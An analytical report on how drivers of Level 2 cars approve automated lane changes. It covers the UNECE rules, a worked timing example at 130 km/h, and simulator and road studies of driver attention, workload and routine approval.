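The indicator has to flash for at least three seconds before the car starts to cross the line. UNECE accepts a shorter time where national traffic rules permit it and other road users still get enough notice. While the car is crossing, the system should add no more than 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to any caused by a bend in the road. At that limit, moving 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a motorway lane, takes at least three seconds.

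UNECE's rules also protect the driver behind from sudden braking. During the procedure, the system may not brake harder than 2 m/s² except to avoid or soften an imminent collision. If the vehicle behind ends up too close, the system may not increase its braking for at least two seconds after the lane change, unless the road, the traffic or the risk of a collision requires it.

The gap can close while the indicator is flashing. The system then has to cancel the lane change and inform the driver. To the driver, this can look as though the car has ignored the approval, particularly if they have not noticed what the system detected.

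The driver may also be unsure whether the system has registered the approval. UNECE requires the system to inform the driver of an ongoing manoeuvre, but its 2024 rules on driver information do not require it to acknowledge the approval separately. When the driver approves with a button, the system switches on the indicator, which can then serve as an acknowledgement. A driver who uses the stalk has usually switched the indicator on by hand, so it flashes whether or not the system has accepted the approval. An unsure driver may push again, or start to steer and so override a lane change that the system was about to make.

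### Four seconds at 130 km/h

A worked example shows how far the gap can shift. An attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice the prompt, 2 seconds to check the mirrors and blind spot, and 0.5 seconds to press the button. These durations are assumed, not measured. The car is doing 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and has not yet had to slow down for the lorry. When the prompt appears, another car is 150 metres behind in the overtaking lane and travelling 50 km/h faster, so it gains 13.9 metres every second. Both cars hold their speed, and the indicator comes on as soon as the driver approves.

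| Moment | Time since the prompt | Distance the car has covered | Gap to the approaching car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt appears | 0 s | 0 m | 150 m |
| The driver notices it | 1.5 s | 54 m | 129 m |
| The driver finishes checking | 3.5 s | 126 m | 101 m |
| The driver approves | 4 s | 144 m | 94 m |
| The car may start to cross the line | 7 s | 253 m | 53 m |

In the four seconds before the driver approves, the car covers about 144 metres and the approaching car gains about 56 metres on it, so the gap shrinks from the 150 metres the system offered to 94. The driver may not have seen that the gap was this small. If they looked in the mirror first and over the shoulder afterwards, the gap in the mirror was closer to 129 metres.

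When the driver presses the button, the gap is still larger than the 74-metre minimum calculated earlier. Three seconds later it is well below the minimum, and the system has to keep the car in its lane. To cross at that point, the car would have needed a gap of about 171 metres when the prompt appeared. A well-designed system would calculate this in advance and not offer the 150-metre gap, provided its sensors could detect a car that far back.

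The difference is larger if the driver is less attentive. UNECE allows a driver to look away for up to five seconds before the system has to warn them. If this driver noticed the prompt only after five seconds and then took the same time to check and press, the approaching car would gain about 104 metres before the driver approved the lane change.

The distance the approaching car gains depends only on the difference in speed, so it is the same when a car is stuck behind the lorry at 85 km/h and another comes up at 135 km/h, a common situation on motorways.

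A slow answer can also apply to a different gap. The approaching car in the example needs about 11 seconds to draw level. A driver who waits until it has passed and then presses the button is agreeing to move in behind it, although the system had offered the space in front. The button signals only agreement to the lane change, not which gap the driver means, and the system chooses the moment. The late approval does no harm if the prompt is still on the display and the space behind the passing car is free, but if the system has withdrawn the prompt, the driver gets no lane change even though waiting was sensible.

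### How long is "sufficient time"?

Both the original text and the 01 series require the system to give the driver sufficient time to confirm, but neither specifies how long that is. Under the original text, the manufacturer must explain the timing of the prompt to the approval authority. On the assumptions above, the driver would need at least four seconds.

There are good reasons not to fix a number. Four seconds may be plenty on an empty motorway but too little near a junction, where the driver must also watch merging traffic and read signs. A longer limit also has a drawback, because in the example each extra second brings the approaching car 14 metres closer. But without a number, two authorities can accept quite different timings, and neither drivers nor researchers can tell what the authorities considered sufficient.

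In September 2017, experts drafting requirements for driver-initiated lane changes under Regulation 79 could not agree on the point in the procedure from which to count the driver's reaction, so they had no agreed meaning for "reaction time", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Requirements applicable to ACSF of Category C1*. (ACSF, for automatically commanded steering function, is Regulation 79's term for automatic steering.) Two months later OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, presented tests of how quickly drivers react to the indicator coming on and to the lane change itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *Presentation on lane-change reaction times*, 2017). Reaction time came up again under Regulation 171, in a task-force paper (GlobalAutoRegs, *DCAS lane-change procedure and reaction time*).

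A longer dispute concerned how much time may pass between the start of the procedure and the crossing of the line. AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, proposed allowing up to seven seconds for driver-initiated lane changes under Regulation 79. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain, Japan and the European Commission supported the proposal in 2021, and that Korea preferred an even longer time. The Netherlands and Norway opposed it, and the Norwegian expert questioned what longer limits would achieve. The Dutch expert had earlier argued that the vehicle dynamics problems that prompted the request came from one manufacturer's design choices, not from the regulation. AVERE withdrew the proposal, apparently in January 2023, according to session records reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

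A longer wait lets the car hold back until a space opens, without the driver having to start again. But a car approaching 50 km/h faster gains 97 metres in seven seconds, so the driver's mirror check is badly out of date by the time their own car crosses the line. Regulation 171 sets a three-second minimum for the indicator but no maximum, and requires only that the system complete the manoeuvre without undue delay.

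Delay after the approval seems worse than delay before it. The system can keep measuring the gap both before and after the approval, and withdraw the offer if the gap shrinks, but once drivers have approved, they have already checked and may not look again. Limiting the time between approval and crossing would therefore do more to keep the driver's judgement relevant than guaranteeing a longer prompt. The 01 series partly addresses this by linking the driver's look to the start of the manoeuvre, although one manufacturer could still interpret an "adequate period" as two seconds and another as eight.

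The amendments drafted in May 2026 would not set a specific confirmation time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft for the 01 series still requires "sufficient time" and removes a cross-reference to other requirements from the same paragraph. It also specifies that only disengagement of more than two seconds prevents a manoeuvre from starting, so a quick glance at the prompt would not block the lane change. A parallel draft amends the same paragraphs of the original text, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

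Both drafts would also change the rule on approaching vehicles at speeds up to 60 km/h. In the 01 series, a system could depart from the minimum gap at those speeds if the manufacturer explained its approach to the authority. This is practical because drivers in slow, dense traffic often move into smaller gaps and rely on others to let them in. A driver who approves such a lane change has to judge whether the car behind will make room.

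## What a confirmation prompt costs in attention and workload

A confirmation prompt takes up very little of a driver's time, but it comes when the driver most needs to watch the traffic. Researchers have measured how much spare attention drivers of Level 2 cars have, and how much a dashboard display draws their eyes before a lane change. The main experiments did not ask drivers to approve anything, so they allow only an estimate of how much attention and effort approving a manoeuvre takes.

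### The claim that prompts distract

Critics of driver approval can call the prompt a distraction, because if the car overtook a lorry without one, the driver could keep looking at the road instead of reading a message and pressing a button.

This comparison leaves out the message that comes with a system-initiated manoeuvre. A driver who may want to cancel has to find out what the car is about to do. Dropping approval removes the button press, but it removes the glance only if the car announces the manoeuvre by sound or the driver ignores the announcement.

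In a presentation to regulators on new uses of driver assistance, Bocharov (2021) listed system-initiated manoeuvring among manufacturers' main requests and said the primary purpose of continuous assistance is to reduce workload. A confirmation step that adds work conflicts with that purpose, but this does not make it dangerous.

Tesla has asked for exemptions from the 01 series for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most capable Level 2 system. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets authorities approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated web page of evidence for regulators, requests permission for system-initiated manoeuvres on and off highways, without hands-on requests, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. Tesla objects that the rules suit deterministic software, not a neural network, and that they prevent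 "intuitive and safe actions". It also argues that the system would make roads safer, but that the rules limit usability and comfort so much that drivers will not adopt it. Its summary of objections does not mention distraction by confirmation prompts.

Comfort deserves some weight because drivers do switch off assistance they dislike. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a study for the motoring federation FIA, drew on almost 13,500 survey responses, mostly from European drivers. Only 12.8% of drivers actively switched off adaptive cruise control, which they rated highly, while 30.7% switched off lane-keeping assistance, which they found imprecise and poor at reducing stress. These results concern steering and speed control, and a prompt may irritate drivers less than an unwanted tug at the wheel. But if drivers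 turn off automated lane changes to escape the prompts, they lose the relief, along with any safety benefit the system offers.

Tesla also reports that, across 513 million lane changes in North America, its driver monitoring had issued a warning in the preceding seven seconds in 2.5% of cases, or nearly 13 million, and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. The absence of a warning is weak evidence that a driver's mind was on the road. More importantly, Tesla's summary gives no matching figure for lane changes that drivers confirmed, so these percentages cannot show whether removing the prompt made drivers more or less attentive.

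These figures also need caution in Europe because the American and European versions of the system are not comparable, according to *explanation of european type approval tesla with provisional validity in the netherlands* from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) questions the safety statistics Tesla submitted to support its application. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. The lane-change percentages are also a company's own claims and need an independent check before anyone bases a rule on them.

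### How much attention drivers have to spare

How much attention and effort a prompt takes depends partly on what the driver would otherwise have been doing. The Department for Transport review found that drivers paid less attention under Level 2 than in manual driving. It draws on 28 studies of attention, engagement and workload, including 19 real-world studies and seven in simulators.

In one simulator study, drivers with the system on spent more time looking at billboards and recognised more of them afterwards. In an on-road study, drivers who already knew the technology shifted their gaze down and towards the centre console immediately after switching it on. Two other studies found that drivers looked at their mirrors less, which matters most for a lane change. However, Tesla owners in an American study kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time while Autopilot was running.

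These findings weaken the claim that a prompt takes attention away from the road, since the driver may not have been looking there. A prompt does take attention from the road if it interrupts a careful check of the traffic, but it may not if it interrupts a look at a billboard. Whether the prompt then leads the distracted driver to check the traffic properly is a separate question about engagement.

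The results on workload are much less consistent. Of the studies in the review that compared Level 2 with manual driving, three found higher workload with Level 2, four found lower and seven found little or no difference. One Dutch on-road study with sixteen drivers appears in two of these categories because its measures gave different results. Drivers with experience of automation rated their workload as lower than in manual driving, and those without rated it as about the same, but the objective measures indicated that mental load had risen in both groups.

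The wider evidence shows the same split. Three of the four studies that found lower workload relied on drivers' own reports, while two of the three that found higher workload used objective measures such as heart rate, brain activity or reaction time. The type of measure is only part of the explanation, since the review also points to small samples and to differences in experience and between simulators and real roads.

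It is a plausible part, though, because the two kinds of measure capture different things. In a questionnaire, drivers sum up a whole drive, and they probably best remember the effort of steering and using the pedals, so the drive feels easier when the system takes those over. Watching for a mistake that the system rarely makes also takes effort, but drivers have little to remember of it. A reaction-time test can detect that effort because it samples the driver's spare attention every few seconds. Heart rate has a different weakness, because it can rise with anxiety and fall with boredom, and neither is the same as effort.

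Confirmation prompts last only a few seconds, so asking drivers at the end of a drive whether the prompts were a burden would measure annoyance better than distraction. Drivers may complain that twenty prompts tired them even when the measured workload was slight, and they may forget a prompt that badly distracted them for two seconds during a merge.

The review warns against applying existing Level 2 research to system-initiated manoeuvres. This limits how far either side of the argument can rely on that research, since most of the review's comparisons are between assisted and manual driving. Many of the studies also lasted only a single drive or a short session, which is too little time for drivers to get used to a system, and only one took place in Britain.

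### Six to eight weeks of practice

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) shows how spare attention changes with experience. It reports a longer experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, with 30 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Each drove one of five car models on two motorways near Salt Lake City, manually and with the system on. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

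During the test drives, a small device taped to the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a finger button against the steering wheel. A driver whose mind is busy should take longer to respond. The researchers also recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The table gives the average response times in milliseconds.

| Road and session | Manual driving | Level 2 | Difference |
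|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway, first session | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight motorway, after practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding mountain motorway, first session | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding mountain motorway, after practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Drivers responded more slowly with the system on, which Strayer and colleagues take to mean that supervising it required more attention than driving without it. Practice reduced the difference by more than half on the straight motorway but hardly at all on the winding one. At 130 km/h, a car travels only about 1.6 metres in 45 milliseconds, so the delays matter as a measure of spare attention rather than as a direct risk.

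Slow responses can also mean that drivers are under-stimulated. The Department for Transport review cites studies that link slower responses under Level 2 to lower mental workload. Strayer and colleagues give the opposite explanation, which seems to fit their experiment better. Their drivers responded fastest, at 354 milliseconds, when they were parked and had least to do. If boredom had slowed them, the delay on the straight motorway should have grown over six weeks of increasing familiarity, but it shrank.

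The brain recordings were inconclusive, showing no significant effect of automation or practice on the signals the researchers used to measure workload and visual engagement. A researcher sat in the car during the tests, which may have kept drivers more alert than they would have been alone. The review's evidence that practice helps on simple roads appears to come from this experiment, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

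The results suggest that the effect of a confirmation prompt on attention and workload depends heavily on the road. On a straight motorway, an experienced driver has more attention to spare for a message than a new driver does. On a demanding road, experience seems to free up much less attention, which is a reason to delay prompts in difficult traffic.

In surveys during the same project, the drivers reported that the system made driving less stressful and more enjoyable, increasingly so as the weeks passed. But their response times on the mountain motorway showed almost no such improvement.

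The vibration test also resembles the simplest possible prompt, a signal that the driver feels and answers by pressing a button. Drivers responded in under half a second on average and missed only a few per cent of the signals. A real prompt will take longer, because these drivers knew that another vibration was coming within seconds and had nothing to decide. Noticing a signal and pressing a button evidently take little effort, so the demanding parts of approval are reading the message and judging the traffic.

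### Where drivers look before changing lanes

*The effect of information from dash-based human-machine interfaces on drivers’ gaze patterns* (Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues, 2022) tested how dashboard information affects where drivers look before a lane change. Thirty drivers aged 21 to 60 took part in a simulator at the University of Leeds, sitting in a real car cabin inside a projection dome.

The simulated car drove itself in the middle lane at Level 3, while the driver searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen near the gear lever. When the car caught up with a slower vehicle and braked, the driver was to look up, take over and overtake by hand. Each driver completed three drives with six overtakings in each, and each drive had a different display:

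- a blank instrument panel, with only a beep when the automation went on or off
- a panel showing whether the automation was on, off or available
- a panel that also showed nearby traffic and a green arrow when it was safe to change lanes.

The researchers also placed another vehicle in the overtaking lane, 15, 25 or 100 metres away. They analysed where the drivers looked in the three seconds before starting to steer.

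The more information the panel displayed, the larger the share of those three seconds drivers spent looking towards it. With the fullest display, they also looked less at the road straight ahead, but not less towards the mirror and the overtaking lane. The share of time they spent looking towards the mirror and that lane was 10.8% when the other vehicle was 100 metres away and about 17% when it was 15 metres away.

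The type of display, including the green arrow, made no significant difference to how quickly drivers decided. Their average decision time, from looking up to starting to steer, ranged from 1.83 seconds with the other vehicle at 100 metres to 3.09 seconds at 15 metres. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that drivers spent any time the arrow saved on reading the display in addition to making their usual checks. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicted decision times from gaze. Glances at the panel contributed almost nothing to the predictions with the two simpler displays, but were the second most important factor with the arrow. The sample was small for such a model, so this is only weak evidence that drivers used the advice as well as looking at it.

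The effect of distance on decision time is less certain than it appears from the averages. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 0.953 with two degrees of freedom for this effect, and a p-value of 0.0387. That chi-squared value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.62, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The gaze results come from separate tests and do not have this problem.

A confirmation prompt may hold drivers' eyes longer than the green arrow did, because they have to answer the prompt and could ignore the arrow. But the Leeds drivers had been looking at a touchscreen and had to work out the whole traffic situation, whereas a Level 2 driver who has been supervising properly already knows most of it. The car also keeps its distance from the lorry during the glance. These differences make looking away from the road ahead less risky than in Leeds, though not safe, because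 the driver has to notice when the system fails to brake.

Drivers need time to prepare for a lane change even when no display prompts them. In an earlier British simulator study, which the Department for Transport cites, drivers took longer to switch on the indicator when using a Level 2 system than when driving manually. The researchers thought the drivers needed the extra time to check the system and the surrounding traffic. Some of the delay after a prompt may therefore come from getting back into the task rather than from the prompt itself.

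### Sound, vibration and movement

Gonçalves and colleagues recommend exploring other ways of giving drivers information, including displays projected in their line of sight and vibrations from the relevant direction. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, so a sound or vibration should interfere with watching the traffic less than a line of text would.

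The theory applies better to noticing a prompt than to answering it. A chime can signal that there is a proposal, but not whether it is to overtake or to leave the motorway. If the driver has to look at the panel to find out, the chime has changed only the timing of the glance. Speech can carry the whole message, but it takes a second or two and competes with passengers and the radio. Vibration on one side of the seat can indicate a direction if the driver has learned what it means.

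The Department for Transport review describes a few studies of such signals:

- With 22 participants, displays that gave detailed information through both sound and images ranked highest for trust and lowest for perceived risk.
- On a test track, participants found it useful when the car announced a lane change by tilting its body slightly. An announcement of two seconds suited them, with about four seconds in total from its start to the lane change.
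- In another study, spoken messages from the system did not improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and the researchers advised against using them for this purpose.

These results, as the review reports them, concern trust, usefulness and awareness. They do not measure how long drivers looked away or how much effort a reply took, and a sound that people like may still distract them. A direct test would present the same proposals to the same drivers as text, sound and vibration, include lane changes made without a request for approval, and record reaction times and glances. The glances that follow a sound would have to be counted too, because omitting them could make a silent display look worse than it is.

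### Twenty prompts an hour

The total time a driver spends looking at prompts in an hour is a poor measure of the attention they demand. Suppose a driver on a busy motorway receives 20 prompts in an hour and looks at the display for one second each time. The glances add up to 20 seconds, or about 0.6% of the hour. But if the driver takes four seconds to approve, as in the earlier example of a car approaching from behind, each glance takes up a quarter of the time available for deciding. The figures in the table are assumptions, not measurements.

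| Prompts per hour | Glance at each prompt | Share of the hour | Share of a 4-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 s | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1 s | 0.6% | 25% |
| 20 | 2 s | 1.1% | 50% |
| 60 | 1 s | 1.7% | 25% |

Tripling the number of prompts triples the total glance time per hour but doesn't make any single decision more distracting. Halving the length of each glance reduces both the hourly total and the distraction from each decision. A message that drivers can read in half a second would therefore help a manufacturer reduce distraction more than the hourly figure suggests, while cutting the number of prompts would mainly reduce annoyance and interruption.

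The order of the glances matters too. Suppose two drivers each look at the display for one second. The first reads the message, checks the mirrors and then presses the button by touch. The second hears a chime, checks the mirrors, and then looks down to read the message and find the button. When the second driver approves the manoeuvre, the mirror check is at least a second older than the first driver's, and the gap in traffic has kept shrinking in that time.

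Most of the four seconds goes on checks that the driver should make anyway. The prompt adds mainly the glance to a manoeuvre that the driver initiates, since the driver already has to operate the indicator, and mainly the button press to one that the car initiates and announces on a display. At half a second each, 20 presses an hour take 10 seconds. These figures leave out the mental effort of breaking off one task and returning to it, which may last longer than the glance.

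Official guidance on glances deals mostly with duration. In 2013 the American safety agency NHTSA published voluntary guidelines for tasks drivers perform on built-in screens, such as entering an address. Under these guidelines, glances away from the road should average no more than two seconds, few should exceed two seconds, and a whole task should need no more than 12 seconds of looking away. A one-second glance at a prompt is well within these limits. A glance of just under two seconds also meets them, although it would take up almost half of the four-second decision.

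Warning systems allow even longer glances. European rules require new cars to sound or display a distraction warning once a driver travelling faster than 50 km/h has looked down towards the lap or lower dashboard area for about 3.5 seconds. That limit and the five-second limit in Regulation 171 are meant to catch drivers who have stopped watching the road, not drivers who are reading a prompt.

Two researchers cited by the Department for Transport suggest that distraction guidelines and thresholds may need to change for cars with driver assistance. For confirmation prompts, a useful change would be to limit how long the driver must look at the display after the last mirror check. The NHTSA limits treat a one-second look the same whether the driver has to make it when the message first appears or just before pressing the button. Under the changed limit, a design that requires the later look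 would score worse.

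## Whether approving keeps the driver engaged and checking

Having to approve lane changes might keep a driver attentive between them, and each approval might show that the driver has checked the traffic. But a driver who has watched the road closely for ten minutes can still press the button without looking in the mirror. Simulator studies give modest support to the idea that approving keeps drivers attentive, and much less to the idea that it shows they have checked.

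### Attention between lane changes

Drivers who expect prompts may keep track of the traffic or relax until the next one. To find out which they do, researchers have to record where drivers look between prompts.

Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, did this in a driving simulator at BMW. They analysed 85 BMW employees, none of whom worked on vehicle automation, on three motorway rides of about 12.5 minutes each. The simulated car drove itself at Level 3, so the drivers did not have to watch the road, and they could answer trivia questions on a tablet below the windscreen. Four times in each ride the car had a reason to change lanes, either to pass a slower vehicle or to follow its route at an interchange. Each time, a sound and a message came on, and what followed depended on the ride:

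- In the automated ride, the message announced the lane change and the car carried it out.
- In the semi-automated ride, the message offered a lane change. The driver approved by placing both hands on the wheel and operating the indicator, and the car then changed lanes at Level 2 under the driver's supervision.
- In the manual ride, the driver switched the automation off and changed lanes by hand.

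The automated ride corresponds to a system-initiated manoeuvre with an announcement, and the semi-automated ride comes close to a driver-confirmed one.

At the end of each ride, a vehicle ahead braked hard because of a crash. A warning sounded and the automation switched off, leaving the driver about 4.7 seconds to brake or swerve before a collision. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Automated | Semi-automated | Manual |
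|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road and mirrors, between lane changes | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Time looking at the quiz, between lane changes | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Emergency: driver starts to brake | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Emergency: car reaches its hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Emergency: variation in steering angle when swerving | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Emergency: shortest time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |
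| Satisfaction, from −2 to +2 | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Drivers who had to approve lane changes watched the road and mirrors for about 8.6 seconds in every minute, compared with 6.3 seconds when the car changed lanes by itself. They did this while the car required no response from them, which is evidence against the idea that drivers simply relax until the next prompt. The increase was about the same when drivers overtook by hand. But these drivers spent more than half their time on a quiz, whichever way the car changed lanes.

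The emergency results are harder to interpret. Drivers on the semi-automated ride were the slowest to start braking, about a quarter of a second behind those on the manual ride. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that they were unsure whether the system would react by itself. But they reached their hardest braking sooner than drivers on the automated ride, and those who swerved steered more smoothly. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.47 for the differences in time to hardest braking, but its other figures imply 0.047, so a zero has probably gone missing.)

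The researchers take the quicker build-up of braking as a sign that drivers had stayed involved, but a driver who starts braking late also has to brake more sharply. The shortest time to collision did not differ significantly between the rides, so approving lane changes altered how drivers reacted without clearly leaving them a larger safety margin.

### What a Level 3 experiment can show about Level 2

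Because Level 3 allows drivers to look away, the BMW drivers initially watched the road and mirrors only about a tenth of the time. Level 2 drivers normally start out much more attentive. The American Tesla owners, for example, watched the road 89% of the time, so approving manoeuvres has less room to increase their attention. It might help more with drivers who have stopped supervising, who most resemble the quiz players.

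The results from the emergency apply even less well to Level 2 driving. The experiment measured how drivers responded to a Level 3 car's warning to take over. A Level 2 driver may have to notice without any warning that the car has failed to brake, and noticing this depends far more on where the driver is looking.

After approving, drivers in the semi-automated ride also had to supervise the car with their hands on the wheel, answer another prompt to return to the right-hand lane and then switch the Level 3 system back on. Some of the extra attention may come from this supervision and not from the approval. The experiment does not show whether a quick press of a thumb button alone would have had the same effect.

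Drivers also had little time to get used to the prompts, with only four in 12.5 minutes. Dillmann and colleagues chose lane changes partly to avoid the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm they have heard too often. A chime introduced every lane change, however, although they describe their method as free of alarms. Drivers could likewise stop responding to a chime that never signals anything urgent over a few months.

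Drivers looked at the road and mirrors for about two seconds more per minute in the semi-automated ride than in the automated one, but they liked it less. They rated the automated ride the most satisfying and the most useful, with the semi-automated ride second on both scales. All the ratings were positive, though the drivers were employees judging their own company's kind of product. The experiment shows, on a small scale, the conflict between relieving drivers of work and keeping them supervising the car.

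### Pushing the stalk or taking back the wheel

A manufacturer that wants to involve the driver could go further than asking for approval and hand back the steering for each lane change. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing behaviour*, tested a version of this in the University of Leeds simulator. Their 29 drivers, aged 21 to 60, completed three motorway drives and overtook 12 times in each. Each time, a vehicle pulled into the driver's lane about 180 metres ahead, travelling about 20 mph slower.

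One drive was fully manual. In another, with a Level 2 system, drivers had to switch the automation off, overtake by hand and switch it on again. In the remaining drive, they pushed the indicator lever and the system overtook for them. The researchers label this system Level 3, but they required drivers to monitor it and the road, so for the driver it was much like a Level 2 car with driver-initiated lane changes.

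When the system was going to overtake for them, drivers operated the indicator 5.9 seconds after the slower vehicle appeared, compared with 6.0 seconds in manual driving. When they had to take back control, they needed 7.1 seconds. After taking over, they also varied their speed more and made sharper sideways movements than in the manual drive. The sideways movements became smoother after about six overtaking manoeuvres but stayed sharper than in manual driving. The variation in speed did not improve.

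Drivers who commanded the overtaking got no message alerting them to the slower vehicle, yet they noticed it as promptly as when driving by hand, which suggests they were paying attention to the traffic ahead. The setting made this easy, however. Drivers were told to overtake every slow vehicle, another one appeared about 30 seconds after each overtaking ended, and the overtaking lane was always empty. Madigan and colleagues report no gaze results, so their drivers may never have looked in a mirror. They also did not test a car that overtakes by itself, so the experiment cannot show that commanding a manoeuvre raises attention.

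The two experiments suggest that handing the steering back to the driver gains little. The BMW drivers looked at the road no more after overtaking by hand than after approving, and the Leeds drivers steered less smoothly when they had to take over. The Leeds drivers also preferred using the lever, by 60% to 37%, even though they had no quiz or other task to return to.

### Approving into oncoming traffic

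In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) asked drivers to approve a manoeuvre that was sometimes unsafe, and recorded where they looked before approving it. The 32 participants, whose average age was about 24, sat in a simulator at Ulm University. The simulated car was a Level 4 or 5 concept, able to drive without supervision, but on a two-lane country road a slower vehicle ahead blocked its sensors. Because the car could not detect oncoming traffic, it asked the driver for permission to overtake.

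Until the question appeared, the drivers did a memory task on a touchscreen, comparing each new letter with an earlier one. The question then replaced the task on the screen. Half the approvals required a single click, and half required the driver to hold the button down until the car had moved across. Each driver answered 12 questions, and no car was oncoming when they were asked. On average, they approved after 2.5 seconds.

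The 13th question looked the same, but this time a car was approaching at 100 km/h, about 246 metres away. The two cars were closing on each other at roughly 170 km/h, so a driver who waited a little over five seconds would have seen the approaching car pass.

| What happened at the 13th question | Drivers (of 32) |
|---|---|
| The driver waited until the oncoming car had passed | 8 |
| The driver approved too early, then cancelled without help from the system | 4 |
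| The driver approved too early, and the system had to intervene | 20 |

Three quarters of the 24 drivers gave at least one wrong approval, for a total of 35. Seven of them gave another wrong approval after the system had stopped them once.

The eye recordings explain only part of this. Before approving, most drivers looked mainly at the road ahead, so Walch and colleagues conclude that the majority acted responsibly. But most of them still approved too early. They were looking in the right direction but either could not see the oncoming car, did not notice it or misjudged its distance. A camera that checks only where the driver is looking would have accepted many of these approvals.

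Drivers checked behind them much less. Of the 27 with usable recordings at the 13th question, only six looked in the rear-view mirror before their first response, although another vehicle was following. This finding is more relevant to motorway lane changes, where there is no oncoming traffic and the main danger comes from behind. The following vehicle had never tried to overtake during the earlier questions, so drivers may have learned that they would see nothing important in the mirror.

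The 75% figure is not an estimate of how often drivers approve unsafe manoeuvres on real roads. Walch and colleagues wanted to study wrong approvals, so they kept the car only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle, which hid much of the oncoming lane. Several participants complained about this. The drivers also knew that the car could cancel the manoeuvre, and some may have pressed the button repeatedly until the car accepted. One admitted trying to approve and cancel to get a better view. People would presumably take more care in a real car, where the risk is real.

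Even so, the experiment shows that drivers can approve a manoeuvre without making sure the way is clear. The drivers had come straight from another task, as an inattentive Level 2 driver might, and had 2.5 seconds to read the question, judge the road and find the button. One participant who had needed two interventions said it was too easy to click without thinking.

### What an indicator and two hands prove

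Some lane-change systems accept an operated indicator and hands on the wheel as the driver's command. In *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, a paper for the 2023 ESV international vehicle safety conference, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura argue that these two signals do not guarantee that the driver is watching. The signals show that a hand has moved a lever and that a hand is touching the wheel. They do not measure whether the driver is spotting other vehicles and hazards and responding to them, which supervising a Level 2 car requires.

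The objection does not depend on an experiment, because a driver can hold the wheel and push the stalk while reading a phone in their lap. It applies equally to a steering-wheel button or a touchscreen. The Ulm drivers show that people do approve manoeuvres without making sure the way is clear.

The remedy Fuchs and colleagues propose is open to the same objection. In their design, the driver has to start steering towards the next lane against a slight resistance, and the system takes over the guidance once the car is about 20 centimetres off its planned path. They assume that having to steer will lead drivers to check the traffic as they do in manual driving. To test the design, they had six experienced drivers change lanes at 50 km/h on a kilometre of straight road and measured how much power the drivers put into the steering wheel. This measure of physical effort cannot show whether the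 drivers noticed other traffic, and people who steer entirely by hand also change lanes without looking. Fuchs and colleagues work for JTEKT, which has a commercial interest in solving the problem through the steering.

An approval does, however, show that the person in the driver's seat is awake, has noticed a signal and can operate a control. Requiring approval is therefore a safeguard when a driver has fallen asleep or collapsed, even if other drivers press the button carelessly.

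The timing of an approval gives a little more information. Drivers in the Utah experiment answered a vibration in under half a second on average, so an approval that quick almost certainly involved no new look over the shoulder. A manufacturer could be suspicious of such a quick answer, although the driver might already have been watching the traffic and expecting the offer. A slow answer proves even less, because the driver may have spent the four seconds finishing a text message. The look that the 01 series also requires can help here.

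### How approval becomes routine

Careful drivers can slip into approving manoeuvres out of habit too. If the system is good, checking the mirrors and over the shoulder nearly always confirms what its sensors have already detected. Skipping the check saves effort and almost never has consequences. The lane change feels the same either way, so the driver gets no feedback on whether the check mattered.

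The car's own safeguards make the difference even harder to notice. If a driver approves without looking and the gap has closed, the system should detect this when it repeats its checks and cancel the lane change. The driver has made a mistake, but the experience suggests to them that the car can manage without their checking. In the Ulm experiment, one participant said after such an intervention that their trust in the system had grown substantially.

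Checking for hazards is harder, as well as duller, when they are rare. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They get used to finding nothing and stop searching sooner. The same could happen when drivers check their mirrors. A driver who has found the lane clear 200 times will probably look more briefly the next time and may miss a fast car that is still far back.

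The prompt's sameness adds to this. If the message always appears in the same place with the same chime, and the answer is always yes, the driver can learn to press the button on hearing the chime, without reading the message or deciding whether to approve the manoeuvre. As the proposals improve, drivers also get less practice in refusing them, and deliberately adding bad proposals to keep drivers alert would be undesirable.

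Drivers may be less likely to approve a manoeuvre without checking than computer users are to click away a consent box, because drivers could be hurt if the decision is wrong. Most drivers also learned to look before changing lanes long before they used assistance, and many probably associate looking with moving the indicator stalk. If so, approving with the stalk might preserve the habit better than approving with an unfamiliar button. None of the experiments described here tested this, and people who learn to drive in cars with automated lane changes may never form the habit as strongly.

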